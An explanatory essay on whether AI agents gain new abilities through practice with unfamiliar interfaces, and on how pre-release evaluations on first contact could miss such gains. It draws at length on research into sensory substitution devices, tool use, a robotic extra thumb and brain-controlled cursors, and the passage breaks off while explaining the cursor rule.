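# Capabilities that appear only after an AI practises with a new interface

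## The question and the ideas it depends on

Sensory substitution means delivering information through a different sense from the one that normally carries it, for example by turning camera images into vibrations on the skin. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes an early device of this kind. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, and each vibrator buzzed when its part of a television camera's picture was bright. Some users were blind and others were sighted but blindfolded. When the camera was fixed and nobody corrected their mistakes, users were still close to chance at telling circles, squares and triangles apart after 60 trials. Once they could turn the camera themselves and were told immediately when they were wrong, they got every answer right by the third block of 18 trials. They reported feelings on their backs when the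 camera was still, but objects in front of them when they moved it.

An examiner who ran only the fixed-camera test would have concluded that the ability was absent, and a few dozen trials of a different kind would have shown that conclusion to be wrong. Other devices can be used with very little practice. In *The Unfolding Space Glove*, Kilian, Neugebauer and colleagues (2022) gave six blindfolded sighted people a camera-driven vibrating glove and a ten-minute tutorial. All six completed every obstacle run from the start, and practice only made them faster. Practice can therefore create an ability or improve an existing one.

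The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools or machines. Developers and government institutes run pre-release evaluations to test what a model can do. Many of these tests give the agent a task it has not seen before and score the result. If an agent can use a new tool, interface or robot body well only after long practice, a test on first contact does not measure what it can eventually do. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents are like this, and interpreting them requires knowing where an agent could store what it learns, because the model at its centre usually does not change.

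### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes models as stateless, meaning that each call begins with a fresh context and something outside the model has to rebuild whatever continuity the task needs.

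The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. (Many papers, including this review, call it a harness.) The scaffold first puts instructions, a list of available tools and the goal in the model's context window. The model then produces a request, such as to run a command or click a button. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The agent is the model and scaffold together.

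An AI's interface is the set of observations it receives and actions it can take. A coding agent may use a command line, while a robot may receive camera images and send joint commands to actuators, the devices that turn commands into physical movement. The same model can work through either interface, and its performance depends heavily on what surrounds it. Zhou and colleagues say that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the surroundings rather than the model.

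Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, as Fazl Barez describes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Conversations with users don't change the weights, and when the developer wants to improve the model, a new version goes through the same steps. Freezing makes a pre-release evaluation meaningful because people use the same model that evaluators tested. But people use the model as an agent, and an agent can still learn when its weights are frozen.

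### Where practice can leave a trace

In their 2026 position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort learning after release into three levels by where the system stores what it has learned.

At the first level, the agent's learning is held only in the context window. If an agent tries a command, gets an error and tries another, its next output can depend on both results, but the learning is lost when the session ends. At the second level, the agent writes to an external store, such as a folder of files, and reads from it in later sessions, so it can use earlier experience without any change to its weights. At the third level, experience changes the system's own parameters, usually the weights.

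The first two levels are in everyday use. In January 2026 Barez judged that the leading models were not yet learning in their weights during deployment at scale, and a few months later Pacchiardi and colleagues still described such learning as a subject of research. Most agents now in use therefore have to store what they learn from practice as text or code.

Pacchiardi and colleagues write z for the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, which includes its earlier inputs and outputs, its stored notes and its weights. The answer to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x). If z never changes, the same question gets the same distribution of answers on any day and for any user, but a change in z can change that distribution. They call a system "frozen" only if its z never changes, which is stricter than having frozen weights. An agent with frozen weights and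 a notes folder is not frozen in their sense, and much confusion about whether "the model learns" comes from mixing up the two.

A change in state may not be an improvement. Long contexts can make a model less accurate, and the same paper lists this among the failures already visible. Out-of-date notes can also mislead the model.

### How one attempt reaches the next

Notes are the simplest carrier. The AI company Anthropic describes one version, for its Claude models, in *Memory tool*. At the start of a task, the model requests a list of the files in a memory directory. It then requests the files that look relevant, and their text enters the context window. While it works, it requests changes to the files, such as a new file, a corrected line or a deletion. The next session begins with an empty context window but the same directory. The model only issues requests, which the developer's software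 carries out on storage that the developer controls. The tool comes with an instruction telling the model to assume that its context might vanish at any moment and that anything it has not written down would be lost.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding product loads two kinds of file at the start of each session: files people write, with rules and conventions for the project, and notes Claude writes, with build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has picked up. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes load automatically, so a lesson further down has no effect unless the agent looks for it.

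Programs preserve more than notes do, because the agent can run them without working out the steps again. The best-known case is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It explores, writes code for a task, runs the code, checks the outcome and saves the code to a library if it worked. On later tasks, it can call a saved program as a single action and use it within a longer program.

A skill file sits between the two. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes it as a folder containing instructions, a name and a short description, and optionally scripts, templates and reference material. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions. When a task matches one, it loads the full instructions, and it opens the extra material if needed. In Anthropic's example, a skill for handling PDF documents keeps its form-filling advice in a separate file, which Claude opens only when there is a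 form to fill in.

A skill file looks the same whoever wrote it, but Zhou and colleagues separate skills that people write from skills that an agent distils from records of its earlier runs, discovers by exploring, or assembles from existing ones. This distinction is central to studying practice, because a file written by an engineer can improve an agent that has learned nothing by acting.

The agent's notes may also become more useful with practice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design with two loops. The inner loop updates the stored knowledge after each experience, and the outer loop changes how the agent manages its memory, based on how well its tasks turn out. By practising, an agent built this way would learn both the interface and what is worth recording about an interface.

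### Four ways a score can rise

Suppose an agent completes 20% of a set of tasks in the month of its release and 60% six months later. It may have improved through practice, by using the interface many times, receiving feedback and retaining some of what it learned. An engineer may have supplied a better scaffold or interface, for instance by replacing raw screen images with a labelled list of buttons. The developer may also have retrained the model and shipped the new version under the old name. Or the agent may not have changed at all, and the testers allowed more attempts and counted the best one.

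More attempts can make an agent much more likely to succeed at least once, even if it learns nothing. An agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task on each independent try has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of completing it at least once in ten tries, but its chance on the tenth try is still one in five. The quickest way to check whether practice helped is therefore to look at the success rate on late attempts alone, rather than at the best attempt.

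A simple notation keeps the explanations apart. Write S(model, scaffold, n) for the average score of a given model in a given scaffold after n earlier attempts with the interface. The first-attempt score is S(model, scaffold, 0). The practice gain is

S(model, scaffold, n) − S(model, scaffold, 0),

with the same model and the same scaffold in both terms. A better scaffold changes the second entry and retraining changes the first. Counting the best of several attempts changes none of the three; it replaces an average with a maximum.

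In this notation, a notes folder added by an engineer is part of the scaffold, but the notes the agent then writes count as practice. To separate their effects, an experimenter gives the agent the folder in both conditions and compares its score when the folder is empty with its score when the folder contains notes. Comparing an agent that has a folder with one that has none would mix the two effects.

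The average should also be taken over new tasks. An agent that has saved the answer to a puzzle will do very well on that puzzle, and one that has found a password will get past the login it opens. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify such items as factual knowledge rather than capabilities. A held-out test, meaning tasks that gave the learner no feedback during practice, shows whether the agent has learned anything that applies more widely.

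Few benchmarks report n. Most wipe the agent's memory after each task and average the results, which amounts to repeatedly measuring S at n = 0. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) describes an alternative called Continual Learning Bench, which uses sequences of tasks that share a hidden structure. An agent can discover that structure only if it carries something from one task to the next. Asawa wants to know whether any of the first nine problems helped the agent by the time it reaches the tenth.

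### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. Two models, A and B, operate a simulated crane through thirty unlabelled commands. They run in the same scaffold, which includes an empty notes folder. At each stage the experimenters give each agent 100 new jobs and measure the share it completes, without letting it take notes on those jobs.

| Earlier attempts (n) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
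| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 21% | 24% |
| 30 | 23% | 58% |
| 300 | 25% | 85% |

The first-attempt scores are equal. After three attempts B leads by three points, a gap that chance would often produce with 100 jobs each. After 300 attempts A has gained 5 points and B has gained 65. Perhaps B records which command moves which part of the crane, while A records that the job was difficult. If the experimenters emptied B's folder, B would drop back to 20%, because its weights never changed.

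Counting the best of several attempts does not fix the early test. If each model has a one-in-five chance of success on every job, both have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent first attempts. That figure greatly overstates what A can do, falls well short of what B can do after practice, and does not distinguish the two models.

### When an evaluation would miss the ability

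Let T be the level of performance that matters, for instance the success rate at which an agent becomes useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Let e be the number of earlier attempts that the evaluation allowed, and u the number that the agent builds up in real use. The evaluation misses the ability when

S(model, scaffold, e) < T ≤ S(model, scaffold, u).

That holds only if the practice gain is large, it takes the agent past T, and the evaluation allowed less practice than real use does. In the invented example, with T at 50%, an evaluation that allowed three attempts would miss that B can reach T, while one that allowed thirty would detect it. With T at 90%, B would not reach T within 300 attempts, so the evaluation would miss nothing in that range. For model A, it would miss nothing at either level.

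The size of u is easy to underestimate because several agents can contribute to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can share and work on at the same time. A thousand copies that make ten attempts each could in principle draw on ten thousand attempts. That total somewhat overstates their useful experience, since copies working at the same time cannot build on notes the others haven't written yet, but few evaluators could run even a fraction as many attempts.

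Evaluators usually try to address this through elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance a model can give with better prompts, stronger tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). In the notation, they measure a different model in a different scaffold and hope that the result at a small e is at least as high as anything the ordinary agent will reach at a large u. When that works, the missing practice does no harm.

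Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities if evaluators put in enough effort, but cannot establish upper bounds. Success on a task proves that the model can do it, but failure may mean only that nobody found the right prompt or let the agent practise for long enough.

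Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the objection that elicitation already covers learning after release. They grant that the aim is similar, but reply that current practice ignores specific information about how a system will be deployed. They want evaluators to follow whole trajectories of behaviour instead of single snapshots. Their reply is strongest for interfaces that evaluators cannot access. Evaluators can fine-tune a model on a command line or a popular web browser, but not on a customer's private control software or a robot that nobody has built yet, so the agent first tries to use those after release.

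## What people learn to do with a substituted sense

Little in a person's past prepares them for their first use of a sensory substitution device. Researchers have recorded what people can do with these devices at the start and after hours of use, which gives some idea of how much people can improve over hours of practice. The cause of the improvement is harder to establish, because most users also received explanations and corrections while they practised.

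### The vibrating chair and its users

Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues announced the dental-chair device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), and White and colleagues published a fuller account a year later. The 400 vibrators formed a 20-by-20 grid about 25 centimetres square. Each vibrator was either on or off, so users felt a coarse picture with no shades of grey. They aimed the camera by turning two wheels on its tripod and could also zoom. Thirty blind people and more than 50 sighted people tried the chair, though not everyone did every test. Eight of the blind users trained for more than 40 hours.

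Users needed almost no practice to centre a large white disc in the picture, follow a moving stripe or tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. Blind users did about as well as blindfolded sighted ones. One complete beginner correctly described a hollow tetrahedron, including the shape of the space inside it.

Everyday objects took longer. Seven people who had been blind from birth practised on about 25 things, such as a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They often took up to 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by its fifth presentation they could often name it within 10 seconds. They might only have memorised each particular object, but White and colleagues also noticed, though they gave no figures, that new objects took less and less time as the collection grew, which suggests that users were learning something general. The same users later described arrangements of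 objects on a table, even when one object partly hid another. Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues (2004) say in *Sensory Substitution* that recognising ordinary objects within five seconds takes 10 hours of training.

Trained users were still slower and less accurate than people using sight. Six blind people with 15 to 40 hours of experience judged which of four ways a checkerboard was tilting. They were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average. Six sighted people viewing the same coarse picture on a screen were right 97% of the time and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues attributed much of the delay to the awkward wheels. They blamed the remaining errors more on the coarseness of the grid than on the skin, because even the sighted group made some mistakes.

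### How good is the evidence about moving the camera?

When users moved the camera, they went from reporting feelings on their backs to reporting objects in front of them. Psychologists call this distal attribution, which means taking the cause of a stimulation to be an object away from the body.

The claim that moving the camera matters rests on two findings, one about users' accuracy and one about their experience, and the accuracy finding has better support. In the shape test, users who gained control of the camera also began to receive correction, so either change could explain their perfect scores. White and colleagues also report results for users who received correction but apparently still had a fixed camera. After 54 trials, these users reached 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%, and took about 6 seconds per answer. Users who could also move the camera eventually answered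 within a second. So correction helped even with a fixed camera, and movement seems to have improved performance a good deal further. White and colleagues report no condition with movement but without correction, and they don't say how many people took part.

The finding about experience rests on a few sentences in their discussion. They don't say how many people reported objects as being in front of them or how they collected the reports. Passages from the 1969 paper reproduced in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* add that the reports were spontaneous and came "after sufficient experience". Six blind people had trained extensively by then. Users' behaviour also gives the finding some support, since they sometimes ducked when somebody suddenly turned the zoom lever and the picture on their backs expanded.

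White and colleagues also retracted a stronger version of the claim, their initial assumption that people could recognise little or nothing with a fixed camera. Experienced blind users later judged quickly and almost perfectly whether a grille of lines was vertical or horizontal, while hardly moving the camera. But the same people relied heavily on movement for the tilting checkerboard.

It is also unclear how much practice distal attribution takes. According to Kilian and colleagues, the early users who reported it had 20 to 40 hours of training, and one had 150. Their own participants wore the vibrating glove for two hours and did not clearly report it. But Lenay and colleagues describe it appearing within minutes with a far simpler device, a single light-sensitive cell on one finger connected to one vibrator in the other hand. Blindfolded people who moved their arm freely learned to point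 to a lamp and judge roughly how far away it was, and they became aware of an object in front of them. That awareness disappeared when they stopped moving. Perhaps one on-off signal from a sensor on one's own finger is much easier to interpret than 400 signals from a camera on a tripod.

### Sixty people who knew nothing about the device

Most users in the early studies knew that a camera was involved, and their tasks presupposed an object to find. Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, removed both clues. They blindfolded sixty students and gave them headphones with a webcam hidden on top. Software turned the webcam's picture into sound, using height for pitch, left-right position for the balance between the ears and brightness for loudness. The students knew only that they would hear unfamiliar sounds and have to rate some explanations of them.

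Five groups of twelve students took part. In four groups, the sound followed the student's movements. One of these groups held a glowing ball, two moved a glowing cube with a lever (one with small lights on the wall behind the cube and one without), and one moved only their bodies in front of a cube on a table. The fifth group heard recordings from earlier participants, so their movements had no effect on the sound. After 15 minutes of prescribed movements and 5 minutes of free exploration, everyone rated seven explanations from 0 (not plausible) to 10 (certain).

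Students in the four connected groups gave an average rating of 5.3 to the five explanations in which their movements affected the sound, and 1.4 to the two in which their movements had no effect. The group with recordings showed the reverse pattern, with averages of 2.3 and 6.7. Twenty minutes was enough for the connected groups to discover that they were controlling something, but not what it was. They gave 5.2 to the true explanation, that a camera was filming a luminous object, and 6.4 to a false one, that sensors on the head and hand turned their positions directly into sound.

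The students then passed a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their faces, which interrupted the sound whenever it blocked the camera's view. The true explanation's rating rose to 7.3, making it the favourite, and the sensor explanation's fell to 5.4. Twenty minutes of general movement had not produced this change, but the experimenters chose the cardboard test, and being told to hold cardboard in front of one's face is a considerable hint. The ratings also measure how plausible people found each explanation, not what they perceived. Someone could work out that there must be a camera and still hear only noises in the headphones.

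### What the learner attends to

Siegle and Warren (2007), in *Distance perception in visual-to-tactile sensory substitution*, measured how accurately people could judge distance with a substituted sense. They gave 31 sighted people a light sensor worn on one finger and a small motor worn on the back, which vibrated whenever the finger pointed at a light. In each trial, a blindfolded participant used the device for two minutes to explore a lamp placed somewhere along a 1.93-metre track. The experimenters then removed the lamp, and the participant steered a marker by sight to where the lamp had been. Everyone did 60 trials over two sessions and received no feedback on their accuracy.

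The two groups differed only in their instructions. Eleven people were told to work out the distance from bodily cues such as the angle of the arm. Twenty were told to ignore such cues and attend to the light itself. The group attending to the light became more accurate and more consistent between their first 20 trials and their last 20, and some ended up about as accurate as people doing the task by sight. The group using bodily cues showed no similar improvement. People who said the light felt like a solid object also tended to make smaller errors, although this correlation can't show whether the feeling caused the accuracy or the reverse.

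Twenty participants then continued, eleven with the sensor on the other hand and nine sitting with their bodies turned by 90 degrees. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly. Those who switched hands remained more accurate than they had been at the start, so they had evidently learned more than a set of movements for one arm.

The groups were small and the work was a conference poster, but the result counts against measuring practice in hours or trials alone. Both groups had the same device and the same number of trials, and whether the trials helped depended largely on a sentence of instruction.

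### Training on later devices

The most studied later device is The vOICe, which scans a picture from left to right and turns it into about a second of sound, with higher points producing higher pitches. In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound* (Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues, 2025), sixty sighted adults learned to match sounds to simple black-and-white pictures in about 30 minutes. One group used the normal rule, another used the rule with its two axes swapped, and a control group learned an arbitrary tone for each picture. The test afterwards included pictures held out from training.

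Each question offered five pictures, so guessing would give 20%. Averaged over the three groups, people got 60% right on familiar pictures and 30% on new ones. The control group beat chance only on familiar pictures, as expected, because its tones were arbitrary and learning one gave no information about the next. Both groups with a consistent rule also beat chance on new pictures, but the evidence for the swapped rule was weak. In addition, a person who could tell only that a sound was new could improve on 20% by ruling out the familiar pictures. Kucinkas and colleagues put the guessing rate for that strategy at 33%. After half an hour, people remembered particular sounds well but had only a modest ability to decode new ones.

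Earlier studies used much more training. Kucinkas and colleagues cite one in which people needed ten one-hour sessions to recognise patterns reliably. They also cite Kim and Zatorre, who trained people on more complex pictures with The vOICe for 18 hours over three weeks. According to the entry on sensory substitution in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Kim and Zatorre showed that recognition carried over to objects absent from training. The pictures and devices differed too much to combine these studies into a single learning curve.

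How people practise also affects how quickly they learn. Moon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, compared two courses that taught 63 blindfolded sighted adults to recognise 23 kinds of shape from sound, in six sessions over two weeks. One course introduced shapes in stages, with regular review and explicit comparisons. The other presented the whole set in order. The staged course took an average of 53 minutes of learning time, against 63 for the other. When people answered correctly, those on the staged course took 3.8 seconds after the sound ended, against 5.1 seconds for the others. Accuracy during learning differed much less. The staged course also included more repetitions, so it is unclear from this comparison which feature helped. After about an hour of study over two weeks, people on the staged course still took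 several seconds to decode an 8-by-8-pixel picture.

Blind people tested a more practical device, a wearable travel aid, in *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System*. After five minutes of training, participants walked a 500-metre route with turns and stairs. Their first walks took between 8 and 18 minutes. By the eighth walk, a month later, everyone took about 8 minutes. Because they walked the same route each time, some of the gain must have come from knowing where the stairs were. Testing them on a new route would have shown how much came from skill with the device.

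### Three explanations of the gain

Kevin O'Regan, Alva Noë and Susan Hurley hold that perceiving is partly knowing how one's sensations would change with movement. They call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. When a person walks towards a cup, its image grows, and when the eyes turn right, the image shifts left. The same rules hold for a camera connected to a grid of vibrators, since the picture on the skin grows and shifts in the same way. On this theory, users who move the camera learn that the rules of vision now apply to the skin, and come to perceive objects at a distance. They could not learn the rules without moving the camera, however long they felt the vibrations.

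The theory explains a good deal. In the study by Kucinkas and colleagues, swapping the axes of The vOICe made no significant difference, which fits the idea that consistent rules matter more than any natural resemblance between sound and sight. Lenay and colleagues say that users adapted within seconds when experimenters moved the vibrators to another part of the body and replaced the hand-held camera with one on spectacles. This changed where users felt the sensations, but the rules connecting camera movement to the picture stayed much the same. Experienced users have recognised patterns with a still camera, but this is not a decisive objection because defenders of the theory say movement is needed to acquire the knowledge, not every time it is used.

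Siegle and Warren count their transfer results as evidence against the theory. Switching arms or turning the body changes how arm angle relates to the distance of the light, yet performance held up. A defender could answer that a more abstract rule still held, because the vibration still starts and stops as the finger sweeps across the lamp. But if any successful transfer can be credited to a more abstract rule, the theory is much less useful for predicting when transfer will fail.

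Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, explains the role of movement differently. Vibrations on the back normally mean that something is touching the back, and the brain has to find the most probable cause of what it receives. Ordinary touch can explain the vibrations when the camera is fixed, but it becomes a poor explanation if they change whenever the user turns the camera. Movement also gives the user a sense of where the camera is pointing. Without that sense, even a perfect picture would not show where an object is relative to the body.

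Bayes' rule expresses the first part of this argument:

P(scene | data) / P(touch | data) = [P(data | scene) / P(data | touch)] × [P(scene) / P(touch)]

The last ratio is how likely a distant scene was, compared with touch, before any evidence came in. The ratio before it is how much better a distant scene predicts what the user felt. As an invented example, suppose touch starts out 1,000 times more likely, and each camera movement produces a change that is twice as likely if there is a scene. Ten independent movements multiply the odds of a scene by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two explanations about equally likely. With a fixed camera, the factor stays close to one, so even hours of vibration barely change the odds.

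Auvray and colleagues' cardboard result fits this account well. Students could not tell a hidden camera from position sensors just by moving around, since with either one the sound would change as they moved. They could tell by holding cardboard in front of their face, because it blocks a camera but should not cut off sound controlled by position sensors. However, the inference Briscoe describes is unconscious, and the students were deliberately rating explanations, so the match is only suggestive.

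Briscoe's account also implies that a user who never controls the camera could learn if given accurate information about where it is pointing. Briscoe offers this as a possibility in principle and cites no experiment on a vision device, relying instead on studies of people wearing prism glasses, some of whom adapted without moving themselves. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, ran a closer test with a hand-held vibrating device. People whose arms moved only because a partner was moving judged widths correctly 72% of the time, compared with 71% for the partners. Several participants solved the task by counting how long the vibration lasted, so the result is weaker evidence about perception.

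Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher, and Malika Auvray, who led the experiment with the sixty students, have argued for a third view, that using a device is like reading. A reader still sees letters but learns, through teaching and effort, to get words from them. A trained user likewise still feels or hears the signal but learns to get shapes and positions from it. On this view, the device neither restores sight nor acts as an ordinary extension of touch or hearing. If they are right, learning should depend heavily on instruction, vary a lot between people and draw on skills the learner already has.

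Briscoe cites a finding by Kim and Zatorre that blindfolded people could identify pictures from The vOICe, a picture-to-sound device, at better than chance before any training, provided someone had explained the conversion rules. Moon and colleagues found that a staged course speeds people up. Sighted learners may also be drawing on years of experience with pictures. In *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, Martin and Le Corre discuss an experiment with another picture-to-sound device in which blindfolded sighted people were subject to the Ponzo illusion, where converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, but nine people blind from early life were not. Martin and Le Corre suggest this is because the blind participants had little experience of flat pictures that represent depth.

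In Siegle and Warren's experiment, only the people told to reason from the angle of their arms failed to improve. This doesn't refute the comparison with reading, because fluent readers don't reason from the shapes of letters either. The users who ducked are a better objection, because they reacted to an expanding picture as if something were about to hit them, and it is hard to see why a decoded message would have that effect.

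On this evidence, movement is a very good way for learners to get the information they need, but it hasn't been proved that nothing can replace it. Briscoe's account best explains the laboratory findings, while the comparison with reading better explains why progress is slow and depends so much on teaching. The two are compatible, since a person might quickly infer that something is out there and then spend many hours learning to tell what it is. Whether movement can be replaced matters to anyone measuring practice. If users need only information, a teacher or an engineer can supply some of it and shorten the practice, but written instructions won't be enough if users must discover the rules by acting.

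### Why few blind people use the devices

By 2004 the vibrating chair and its successors had existed for more than thirty years, and Lenay and colleagues called their failure to spread among blind people a puzzle. In *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, Bach-y-Rita also acknowledged the delay in practical use. OECS still describes the devices as "barely used" and suggests poor design and the mental effort they demand as possible reasons.

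People have succeeded at a narrow range of tasks with a substituted sense. In *Seeing with the Brain*, Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003) report that users could bat a ball as it rolled off a table with over 95% accuracy, and that a blind worker did inspection and assembly on an electronics production line by pressing the abdomen against a grid of 100 vibrators. Experienced users could also recognise the face of a wife or girlfriend, but they were upset to find that they felt no emotion when they did. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare this to learning swear words in a second language as an adult, when a speaker understands the words but doesn't feel their force. They thought the emotion might develop with much longer use.

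Practice cannot restore detail that the device discards. A grid of 400 on-off points can't transmit fine texture, and the skin and ears have limits of their own. *Designing sensory-substitution devices*, a review by Kristjánsson and colleagues, argues that designers need to understand both what a blind person needs to know and how much the chosen sense can convey. A person can therefore improve enormously with practice but still be held back by these limits, and may sensibly prefer a cane.

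### How far a first session would have misled a tester

The size of the error depends on the task and on which test the tester chose.

| Task | At first | Later | Practice in between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving stripe | Correct almost at once | Little room to improve | None needed | White and colleagues |
| Telling three shapes apart, with correction and a movable camera | 33% expected from guessing | 100% | Fewer than 54 trials | White and colleagues |
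| Identifying an everyday object | Up to 15 minutes | Often within 10 seconds | Four earlier presentations | White and colleagues |
| Walking a fixed 500-metre route | 8 to 18 minutes | About 8 minutes | Seven earlier walks | *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System* |

A tester who used moving stripes would have judged the user's ability correctly on the first day. With the three shapes, the tester would have badly underestimated it after five trials but judged it correctly by the end of the session, provided the user could move the camera and was told about mistakes.

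Everyday objects would have produced the largest error. If the tester had allowed one minute per object, a user who needed 15 minutes would have scored zero, but might have passed easily on the fifth presentation. The change from 15 minutes to 10 seconds is ninetyfold, but it compares a slow first attempt with a good later one on the same object. The gain was presumably smaller for new objects. White and colleagues did not publish scores for the same users on unfamiliar objects in their first hour and their fortieth, which would settle the question.

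## Tools, added limbs and neural interfaces

Tools, robotic limbs and brain implants change what a person's commands do, whereas a sensory substitution device changes the sensory input a person receives. The user has to learn which movements, muscle contractions or patterns of brain activity now produce which effects. Most people can do this within two minutes for a robotic thumb, while monkeys needed about a week for one kind of brain-controlled cursor.

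### Rakes, grabbers and rods

Japanese macaques don't normally use tools in the wild, but they can learn to pull in distant food with a rake after two weeks of intensive training. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues studied how this affects neurons in the parietal lobe that respond both to touches on the hand and to things seen near it. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, these neurons' visual receptive fields (the areas where they respond to things seen) expanded after the monkeys used the rake, taking in the distant space that only the rake could reach. The expansion faded when the monkeys went back to collecting food by hand. They presumably still knew how to use the rake, so the expansion seems to have depended on what they were doing at the time.

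Other changes built up slowly. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes brain scans of three macaques during rake training. Their grey matter began to increase after a week, grew by up to 17% at the most affected points, and generally peaked when the animals' performance levelled off.

In people, much shorter use of a tool has a measurable effect. In a 2009 experiment, Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues had people pick things up with a mechanical grabber for 10 minutes. *Tool-use*, a review from the same research group, reports that when the participants then reached with their bare hands, they took longer to reach their top speed and that speed was lower, as in people with naturally long arms. The opening of their fingers did not change. *The Embodiment of Objects* adds that the grabber was 40 centimetres long and that participants afterwards located touches on the elbow and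 the middle fingertip as farther apart. However, *Tool Embodiment* reports that the effect was limited to tests that drew on the body schema, the unconscious representation that guides movement, and that people's conscious picture of their arms stayed the same.

These aftereffects on the bare arm show that using a grabber for 10 minutes changes how people move, but they don't show how well people handled the grabber in the first minute or the tenth.

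People can also feel through a tool. In an experiment that Luke Miller and colleagues published in 2018, people located touches along a hand-held rod. *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* (2026) recounts later work confirming that people do this precisely along the rod's full length, not only at its tip. In one such experiment, *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* (2023), 40 people held a 60-centimetre rod while a board hid the whole arm from view. Adults have used pens, cutlery and sticks for decades, so the rod is a new object but a very familiar interface, and these experiments don't show that the ability needs no practice.

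### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a 3D-printed robotic thumb that straps to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls it with their big toes, a skill nobody grows up with. Pressing with the right toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. The thumb moves further the harder the wearer presses, and returns when they let go.

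Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested the Thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition in London, aged 3 to 96. Four small children could not wear it or press hard enough to control it. The other 592 had up to a minute to hear the instructions and try the Thumb, then a minute to move as many objects as possible into a basket. Some moved pegs with the Thumb alone, and others moved foam shapes with the Thumb and their own fingers together. In total, 579 (98%) succeeded, with a median time of 3.5 seconds per peg and 5.3 seconds per foam shape. Ten of the 13 who failed had not used the Thumb as instructed, and some may have misunderstood the instructions.

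This is strong evidence that new actuators don't always need long practice. But success only meant using the Thumb to move objects in tasks that the researchers had designed for beginners, and the results differ under a harder standard.

*Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (Kieliba, Clode and colleagues), an earlier laboratory study, followed 20 people who used the Thumb for five days. They had it switched on for about three hours a day and moved it for nearly half that time, or about seven hours in all. Their one-handed tasks included building a tower of wooden blocks, stirring cups and stacking rolls of tape, and they improved on every task. They could already touch the Thumb to their fingertips before training, but became much better at it, even when blindfolded.

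Some of that improvement had nothing to do with the Thumb. Eleven other people did similar training while wearing a Thumb that could not move, so they used only their five fingers. They improved by similar proportions on nearly all the training tasks, presumably because they were getting used to them. The fingertip test is a better measure of skill with the Thumb. Both groups took it with a working Thumb before and after the five days. The group with the static Thumb also improved on this test, just from taking it twice, but significantly less than the group that had practised with a working Thumb. The difference between the groups' improvements is a fair estimate of what practice with the Thumb added.

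After five days, people with a working Thumb still generally did worse on the training tasks than people using only their own fingers, except on tasks where the Thumb held one thing and freed the fingers to do another. Kieliba and colleagues concluded that people would need extensive practice over a long period to benefit from such a device. Learning to use the Third Thumb therefore takes two minutes if the user only has to move a peg, but many weeks if the user has to outperform an ordinary hand.

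### Moving a cursor with brain activity

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. It is useful for studying practice because the experimenter writes the rule linking activity to commands and can change that rule without altering anything else.

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues studied two rhesus monkeys with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A monkey had 7.5 seconds to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, and got juice if it succeeded. The computer moved the cursor using only the firing rates on 85 to 91 recording channels, so the monkey's hand movements had no direct effect.

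Those channels do not vary independently. Neurons share inputs and inhibit one another, so some become active together while others tend to do the opposite. At the start of each day the researchers used a statistical method, factor analysis, to find ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of this shared variation. They called the range of activity that these patterns can produce the intrinsic manifold. The computer then set the cursor's velocity with a rule that can be written in simplified form as

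new velocity = A × (previous velocity) + K B u

Here u is the list of firing rates. B turns that list into the strengths of the ten patterns, and K turns those strengths into horizontal and vertical velocity. The term with A carries over some of the cursor's existing motion.

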